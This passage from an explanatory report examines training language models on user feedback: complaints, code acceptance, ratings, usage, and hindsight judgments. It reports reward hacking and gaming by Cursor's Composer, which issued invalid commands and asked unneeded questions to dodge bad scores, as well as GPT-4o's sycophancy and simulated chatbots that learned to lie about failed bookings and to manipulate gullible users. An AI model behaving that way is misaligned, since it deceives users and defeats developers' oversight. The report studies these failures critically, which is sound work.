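Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to replace those that had drawn complaints, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They trained older, weaker models on these replies. For comparison, they also trained on new replies to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the results for one model, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex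 requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training with the complaints improved the model's answers to the short questions, but on the complex ones it did worse than before training. A second model, Mistral-7B, also scored much lower on WildBench when trained on replies written with the complaint in view than when trained on replies written without it (31.8 against 51.7). The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely. For example, one user's complaint that an answer was too short doesn't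 mean the next user wants a long one.

A newer method has produced better results. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do not sort follow-ups into praise and complaints, and do not need a stronger model to rewrite the replies. They show the chatbot the user's follow-up, and compute how likely it would have been to write each word of its original reply if it had known what the user would say next. The training signal for each word, or part of a word, is

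signal = log[P(word, given the follow-up) / P(word, without it)]

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and objects when the chatbot adds an explanation. Suppose the chatbot originally had a 60% chance of continuing after "yes," but a 6% chance when the objection is added to its input. The signal for continuing is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3, so training makes the extra words less likely. The probability of "yes" barely changes, so its signal is near zero. A follow-up unrelated to the quality of the reply should also change the probabilities very little.

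Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points on difficult math and coding problems.

This is good evidence that follow-ups contain usable information. The poor results of Liu and colleagues may be due more to how they used the complaints than to the complaints themselves, but the two studies are hard to compare because the models and most of the tests were different. Higher test scores also don't show that the people who wrote the follow-ups would be more satisfied.

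Both methods learn only from people who write back. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations but left out around 6,000 because they consisted of a single question and reply. Some of those users presumably got what they needed, and others gave up. Excluding these conversations is safer than Chai's rule, which would have counted them all as failures, but the training data then overrepresents people who had more to say.

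Users who write back may not be giving feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to adapt a chatbot to an individual user, assumes that when users give feedback, they are on average trying to get a more satisfying reply. It acknowledges that a follow-up may simply continue the task, and that users' goals may change. For example, someone who asks for a recipe and then for a shopping list probably has no complaint about the recipe.

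### Accepted and edited code

Programmers' tools produce some of the clearest traces. An autocomplete system shows a suggestion in gray, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Jackson and colleagues explain how Cursor turned this choice into a reward, using a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

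0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's training encourages the system to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, though the actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. The new system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people otherwise worked as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore. That seems a real improvement, and detecting it didn't require a survey.

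But someone has to decide what counts as a rejection. In an experiment described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software recorded a rejection if the user did not press Tab within ten seconds or made another edit first. It would therefore have recorded a rejection when a programmer spent 12 seconds carefully checking a suggestion.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. For *When to Show a Suggestion* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing or thinking when each suggestion appeared. A model given these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. Usage logs do not contain this information, so a reward model trained on them may score a suggestion too high or too low because of the programmer's state of mind.

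Training a system on which suggestions programmers accept can also favor shorter suggestions. Suppose a system can write five lines of code, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. All five would be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the system would get a higher acceptance rate by offering one line at a time.

Mozannar and colleagues looked for this bias using data on about 169,000 suggestions that GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, then tested it on 164 programming problems with known solutions. For each problem, the model scored the whole solution and every possible beginning of it. When the first few lines were already in place, the highest-scoring option was no more than the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40,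 it was a single word or symbol. The bias did not appear when the model had only a description of the problem. Copilot may also have shown many short suggestions, in which case the bias came partly from the data.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code, which is a better trace because people often accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. But training on this count alone would favor length, and an early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning did produce overly long suggestions padded with comments. The company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

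GitHub used logs differently for a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It trained the system on recorded editing sessions from volunteers, then on evaluations by another AI model that applied written criteria for a good edit. It used the rates at which people accepted or hid suggestions to decide which version to release. Over one summer, it tested nearly 30 candidates and released none of them. Choosing among finished versions can still favor one that happens to exploit the measure, but it optimizes for the measure much less strongly than training does, because the system is not rewarded for every accepted suggestion.

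The most detailed disclosure from 2026 came from Cursor in March. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer, its AI coding agent, on user behavior. The signals include whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The full cycle of collecting data, updating the model, testing it for obvious regressions and releasing it takes about five hours, so Cursor can repeat it several times a day.

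In a live test, edits by the newly trained model were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also arrived about 10% faster. Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone can change how people behave, so some of the improvement may have come from faster replies rather than better code.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a program, it has to issue a command in the correct format. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid commands, so the model began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures did not count. The engineers fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures. The model also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose points for a bad edit but not for code it had not written. Any single question could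 have looked sensible, since a good programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear. The engineers noticed the problem because the overall rate of editing was falling, and they changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are involved, because users who are trying to get something done will object to it, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. That is a fair point about failures that users notice quickly. But Cursor says it usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw may stay in the code for months before anyone finds it. Until then, the log would count the flawed edit as one the user kept.

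### Whether more use means more benefit

Training on usage would be less risky if people who used a system more also benefited more. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how ChatGPT use relates to emotional well-being by analyzing ordinary use on the platform and running a randomized trial.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The study focused on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of other voice users. Some signs were more than twice as common among the heaviest users, but a small minority of those users accounted for much of the difference. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the heaviest users were only slightly more likely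 to call ChatGPT a friend. The logs therefore suggested a larger difference between the groups than the survey did.

These comparisons are correlational, so the platform data cannot establish whether the chatbot made people more attached or whether people who already felt attached used it more. Some users showed more emotional signs over time, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behavior or events in the users' lives caused the change.

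*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, but they did not assign how long people chatted. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes.

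People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and socialized less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive or harmful use. The researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores on each measure, so the result is less likely to be explained by lonely people chatting more from the start. But some people may have chatted more because their month went badly. The trial was randomized, but participants chose how much to chat, so this result is a correlation.

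People were randomly assigned a version, so the differences in time spent can be attributed to the version. They used the text version for 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the engaging voice for 6.2. The outcomes suggest that more use does not always mean more harm. Among people who spent the same amount of time, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though this advantage shrank or disappeared with heavier use.

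Comparing text and voice users who chatted for the same amount of time is less reliable than comparing the randomized groups. The version people got affected how long they chatted, so text and voice users who spent the same time may have been different sorts of people. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

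The studies do not establish that heavy use harms people, but they give a developer no reason to treat extra minutes as a benefit. The engaging voice led to more use than text and, at average levels of use, somewhat better outcomes, while the heaviest users generally did worse. An operator who knew only the total minutes could not tell these cases apart.

With coding tools, researchers can compare use with finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured how activity changed after developers adopted AI tools, compared with similar developers. The number of commits, or saved changes to code, increased by 40% with autocomplete. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and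 180% once they also had agents that work on their own.

The 180% rise in commits came with much smaller increases later in the process, with 50% more projects and only 30% more releases, according to Demirer and colleagues. Developers were making more than twice as many commits per release as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). This was not a randomized experiment, and developers who adopt a new tool may have been about to start a busy period anyway, but that would not easily explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

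The researchers' explanation is that people have become the bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works, and AI can replace little of that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human work of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace any of the other. If this is right, much of the extra code had to wait for a person, even if it was good. A coding tool trained to increase commits could get a better score while adding to the code that is waiting.

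Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen moderately but total usage had not. This is some evidence that the extra software has not yet done much for the public. However, total usage is also a behavioral trace, and an app that does its job faster may be used less.

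## Training AI on ratings and later judgments

A developer who doubts that more use means more benefit can ask people what they think. But people can give a reflective judgment only if they have the time and information to form one, and most of the ratings used to train AI systems come from people who have neither. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to pay off a loan early. A developer could find out whether the reply was good in three ways.

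| | Momentary rating | Paid comparison | Verdict after the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The borrower, right after reading the reply | A hired rater, who reads two replies to the same question | The borrower, months later |
| What they know | Their own finances, and how the reply made them feel | The developer's guidelines, and what a different reply looks like | What happened after they took the advice |
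| What they usually don't know | Whether the reply is correct | The borrower's finances, and what the borrower will do | What would have happened otherwise |

The hired rater has time to check the arithmetic and no reason to prefer the more flattering reply. The borrower's verdict months later seems the best of the three, but even then the borrower has seen only one course of events.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

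OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company began training on more momentary ratings. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

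OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor the more agreeable reply. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

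Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.04 after all three, so training starts to favor flattery.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their clicks will also do well in a test that uses clicks to measure quality.

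The only warning came from testers who tried the model by hand. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call." By Sunday, two days after the release, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

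OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the live test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. The company said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

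OpenAI published its longer account only a week after the release and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data. The episode is good evidence that tests based on users' approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused it.

### How people rate sycophantic replies

Controlled studies give better evidence that people reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), researchers had people interact with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI about a conflict with someone else. In two studies, participants who had used the sycophantic version rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the sycophantic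 AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

The researchers measured participants' willingness rather than their actions, so the result doesn't show that the AI stopped anyone from apologizing. Some participants may also have been in the right. But the ratings and the stated intention to return both favored the sycophantic AI, so a company that checked one against the other would have found no sign of a problem. Choosing a reaction button because it predicts return visits, as Meta did with its Love reaction, would not necessarily help either. The other person in the conflict, who arguably had the most to lose, gave no ratings.

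People's ratings of their own conversations show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of conversations with Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often when the AI risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions than in ordinary conversations. Approval was lower among users whose values or actions seemed to have shifted, which suggests that people can recognize some of the harm, but often only after they have had a chance to rate the conversation.

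Momentary ratings can also favor replies that are bad for third parties. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, and assigned them a motive for each request. A participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants rated each reply immediately, and they preferred a full answer regardless of the motive they had been given.

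Among the replies that held something back, participants most liked those that gave only general information, with no usable details and no mention that anything was left out. These replies drew less than half the negative reactions that flat refusals did. Zheng and colleagues recommend them, and they may well be a kinder way to refuse. But they work by creating what the researchers call an illusion of compliance, so the raters were rewarding replies for hiding a refusal. The participants were also role-playing, and someone who only pretends to want offensive jokes has little reason to think about the people the jokes would offend.

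### Users who are easy to sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what chatbots learn from people's preferences by training them on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other AI models played the users, because repeatedly releasing the chatbots to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated the conversations, and training then made the highly rated replies more likely.

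In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should go. In other settings, chatbots learned to encourage drug use or to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the researchers started with a model that its developer had trained to behave safely.

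At first, the chatbot could sway every simulated user in this way. The researchers then made the therapy-like setting more realistic by giving most users an independent character and making only 2% gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior with that 2% and to behave well with everyone else. It told them apart using cues in the information it had about each user, and could still do so when that information did not describe anyone as gullible.

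To see why training would lead to this, suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and the other 2% only to encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Encourages only the users who want it | 100% |

The developer would see approval rise by two points and might reasonably conclude that the chatbot had become better at adapting to its users.

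Public tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on them than it had before training. When the researchers mixed in examples of safe behavior, up to 75% of the training data, the chatbots scored better on the tests but were barely less harmful in the therapy setting. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

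These results depend on how the researchers told the simulated users to respond. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setting for advice about risky actions is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if a few users reward harmful replies, but they don't show how many real users would reward them.

They also point to an advantage of paid comparisons. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user may have told it a great deal about themselves, so training on users' judgments could also teach it tricks tailored to the individual.

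### What raters reward without being asked about it

Raters as a group share tastes that may differ from what they say matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first reported how important various qualities of an AI's replies were to them, including being factual, safe and creative. Each then held about six conversations. Up to four AI models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. Participants were paid and could compare replies, but they wrote their own messages, so PRISM falls between a paid comparison and a momentary rating.

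Chen and colleagues used the text of the 29,347 replies to calculate a rough proxy for each of seven qualities. Their proxy for being factual and informative was the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words, and their proxy for safety was the number of cautionary phrases. They also measured five features the survey had not asked about, such as length. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation, among replies to the same message and after adjusting for which model wrote them.

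| Feature of the reply | Quality in the survey | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Being well written | +1.6 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | About 0 |

Together, the five features nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. On average, people who said a quality was important to them did not give its proxy noticeably more weight.

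These results are poor evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of the proxies were only weakly related to what participants themselves thought of the replies. Counting capital letters, for example, is a bad way to measure whether a reply is factual. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the reply, the stated priorities did match the ratings. Participants who said they cared more about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Concrete requests were also informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they rated later ones.

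People's priorities are real, but they help little in predicting what a reward model will learn from the ratings. They added nothing detectable even when predicting a person's own choices. A model that ignored individual differences ranked pairs of replies correctly 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information raised that accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11.

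Rewarding length may be reasonable when replies are short. Half the replies had 57 words or fewer, so another sentence may often have added something useful. Participants perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, though the study could not check whether they were. The danger is that a reward model may learn from these short replies that longer is better, and then apply the same rule to a reply of 500 words.

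### Asking after the outcome is known

A rater who doesn't know how the advice will turn out has to guess, and the chatbot can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore propose asking for the judgment after the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is easiest to follow by comparing two calculations:

Value as the user expects it = Σ b(s) × U(s)

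Value in hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having a certain resolution, and U(s) is how good the result is for the user in that state. The two formulas differ only in the probabilities. One uses b(s), which is how likely the user thinks each state is after talking to the chatbot, and the other uses P(s), an estimate that does not depend on what the chatbot told the user.

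In their shopping experiment, a purchase that lacks the feature the user needs is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A suitable purchase is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, no television in the store is 8K, and the chatbot claims that one of them is. If the shopper is now 90% sure of this and believes the price is the lowest available, the purchase seems to be worth

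0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest answer would lead the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0. A rating based on expectations therefore favors the lie. Once the shopper knows the television's actual resolution, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

A company could wait for the real outcome, but that is slow and lets bad advice harm real people. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome instead. After the conversation, a simulated user makes a decision, an AI model predicts the likely consequences, and a judge uses those consequences to compare the chatbot's replies. In the main experiments, one large AI model did all three tasks.

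The researchers trained smaller chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. When the judge gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the users' choices fell, dropping below zero in the shopping setting. Both measures rose when the judge saw the outcome before giving feedback.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could keep or return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

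| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Real value of the choice | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers, even though one left most people regretting what they had done. Training on hindsight also helped a little beyond shopping. On a separate test of whether models make things up, where higher scores are better, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

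The outcome in this experiment was unusually simple. Participants found out within minutes whether a television had the required resolution. The consequences of advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear and have many other causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated situations would need a different kind of simulation. An AI judge provided all the training feedback, and people took part only in the test.

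The method also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't reward the chatbot for deceiving anyone, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said. That seems right, but a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well.

The test with people had another gap, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, that person would never have known and would have had no reason to lower the rating.

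### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even people who know the outcome in detail can be wrong about whether AI helped them. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested this with experienced programmers in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI tools were allowed. The measured effect was

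(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

with an adjustment for how difficult each task was. The researchers also asked the developers and outside experts what they expected, and asked the developers again at the end.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
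| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but after finishing the work, the developers believed it had taken about 80. They knew the projects well, and their estimate barely differed from their forecast.

The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task, so both the measured effect of AI and the developers' mistaken estimate of it relied on self-reports. The developers may have known accurately how long a task took, but to estimate AI's effect, they also had to imagine doing the same task without it. Random assignment removed the need to imagine this by allowing a comparison between tasks.

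Sixteen developers is a small group, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Their projects were unusually large and had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI tool, before. Becker and colleagues said the result did not rule out AI being useful in other settings or later models speeding up the same developers.

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks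 that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR thinks the real speedup is likely larger because the experiment probably missed the developers and tasks that benefit most.

The refusals are a behavioral trace, and they are good evidence that developers want to use AI, because those who declined to join gave up $50 an hour. They are poor evidence of how much time AI saves, since a developer who wrongly believes that it saves time would refuse too. The first trial paid $150 an hour, so the lower pay may also have made people less willing to accept the restriction.

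METR has also tried asking better questions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ because people may use AI to quickly build things they would not otherwise have bothered to build. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

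Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have learned to correct for a common tendency to overestimate, although METR notes that they may have overcorrected or do different work. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

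METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back. They had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measured how much the choice of model matters, but no group worked without AI, so it can't show how far developers now misjudge what AI does for them. When METR published its survey in May, it knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared believed and measured effects in the same people.

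## Combining usage and judgment in one training signal

A company that runs a chatbot may have millions of logged chats but only a few thousand survey answers. Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each reply, so developers who want to use both sources have to combine them into one. Most public information about how to do this comes from social media and video platforms, which have combined clicks with survey answers for years.

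### A weighted sum

The simplest method gives each reply a behavior score b and a satisfaction score s, puts them on the same scale and adds them:

R = w·b + (1 − w)·s

Suppose a user says goodbye to a companion app, which can reply with either a guilt appeal or a friendly farewell. The guilt appeal scores 0.9 for keeping people in the app and 0.3 for satisfaction, while the farewell scores 0.5 and 0.8.

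| Weight on use (w) | Guilt appeal | Friendly farewell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Training would favor the farewell if usage had a weight (w) of 0.5 and the guilt appeal if it had a weight of 0.6. The company will give up w/(1 − w) points of satisfaction for one more point of use, so at w = 0.8 it will give up four. No amount of data can show which weight is right. Choosing it is a decision about how to treat users, although it looks like a technical setting in the code.

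TikTok combines usage and judgment when it ranks videos. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM* how the company predicts a viewer's answers to short surveys in the feed, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results to scores for likes, follows and other actions. The viewer gets the eight to ten videos with the highest totals.

On large platforms such formulas can have hundreds of terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Companies often look for the weights that maximize long-term retention, but there is no agreed way to find them. Experiments are slow and can test only a few combinations, while data from ordinary use mix the effect of a weight with differences between users. Even a company that found the best weights would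 still have made a value choice, because retention is itself a behavioral trace and the company chose it as the goal.

A weighted sum also works badly when one of the signals is nearly always missing. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that viewers respond less than 2% of the time. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore has an answer, and in ordinary training the behavioral data far outweigh the answers. Kuaishou's engineers built a separate part of the model that learns only from the answers, then added its training objectives to the main one, using two weights that they still had to choose.

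### Predicting what people would say

Since most users never answer a survey, developers can ask some of them, fit a model that predicts the answers from behavior and content, and apply it to everyone:

predicted satisfaction = f(what the user did, what the user saw)

The prediction can then serve as the reward. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys like this. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation (0.2²). That may be enough to improve a ranking of thousands of posts, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person liked a particular post. Several also found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

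A model that predicts survey answers can be no better than the survey question. Workshop participants said it is hard to get anything but a four or five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one unfavorable option, "not good," and four favorable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding." People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the second question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen for that reason are not independent evidence of what users want, though choosing it may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation.

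*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to predict satisfaction with AI-written answers from behavior. It covers AI overviews, the summaries that search engines now write above their ordinary results. Search companies have long assumed that someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page was satisfied with it. When there is an AI overview above the results, a fixed rule like this can't show whether the user visited the page because the overview left their question unanswered or because it made them curious about something else.

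The researchers, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, collected 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people who rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up. They also ran a laboratory study in which 31 people made 554 searches. Each search came with about four behavioral signals, such as how long the overview was on the screen, which results the person opened, and whether they searched again.

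The method gives a language model the query, the overview, the signals described in plain words, and the text of the results that the person saw or opened. The model writes down what each signal probably means, marks it as positive, negative or neutral, and then predicts the rating. In one example, someone searched for "Conference poster layout," had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for two-column posters and color schemes. The model interpreted the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was too wordy. A version trained without guidance on individual signals interpreted it as a sign that the overview was comprehensive, and the second search as a sign that the overview hadn't given the user what they wanted. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted."

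The guidance came from a larger AI model, which made five attempts at each training example. The researchers kept the attempts that predicted the user's actual rating, took the majority interpretation of each signal, and discarded signals that hardly affected the rating. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, rewarding it for accurate ratings and for matching these interpretations. The table shows the results on 1,318 searches that were not in the small model's training data.

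| Information and method | Correlation with actual rating | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Query and overview only (the method with the highest correlation) | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Behavior and a quality score, in a standard statistical model | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Each signal interpreted first | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The laboratory study was too small for training. On its data, the method had a correlation of 0.41 and an average error of 0.86 points, barely better than the best statistical model's error of 0.88.

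Interpreting the signals helps, but the predictions are still off by more than a point on a five-point scale. Their correlation with users' ratings is 0.46, so they account for about 21% of the variation. In half of the test searches, the model's interpretations matched none of the reasons the user had given. Everyone in the larger dataset had chosen to answer the pop-up, so the results provide little evidence about people who ignored it. Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a training reward in future. Prediction errors would matter much more in training than in a report on how the overviews are doing.

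### Field tests of survey-trained ranking

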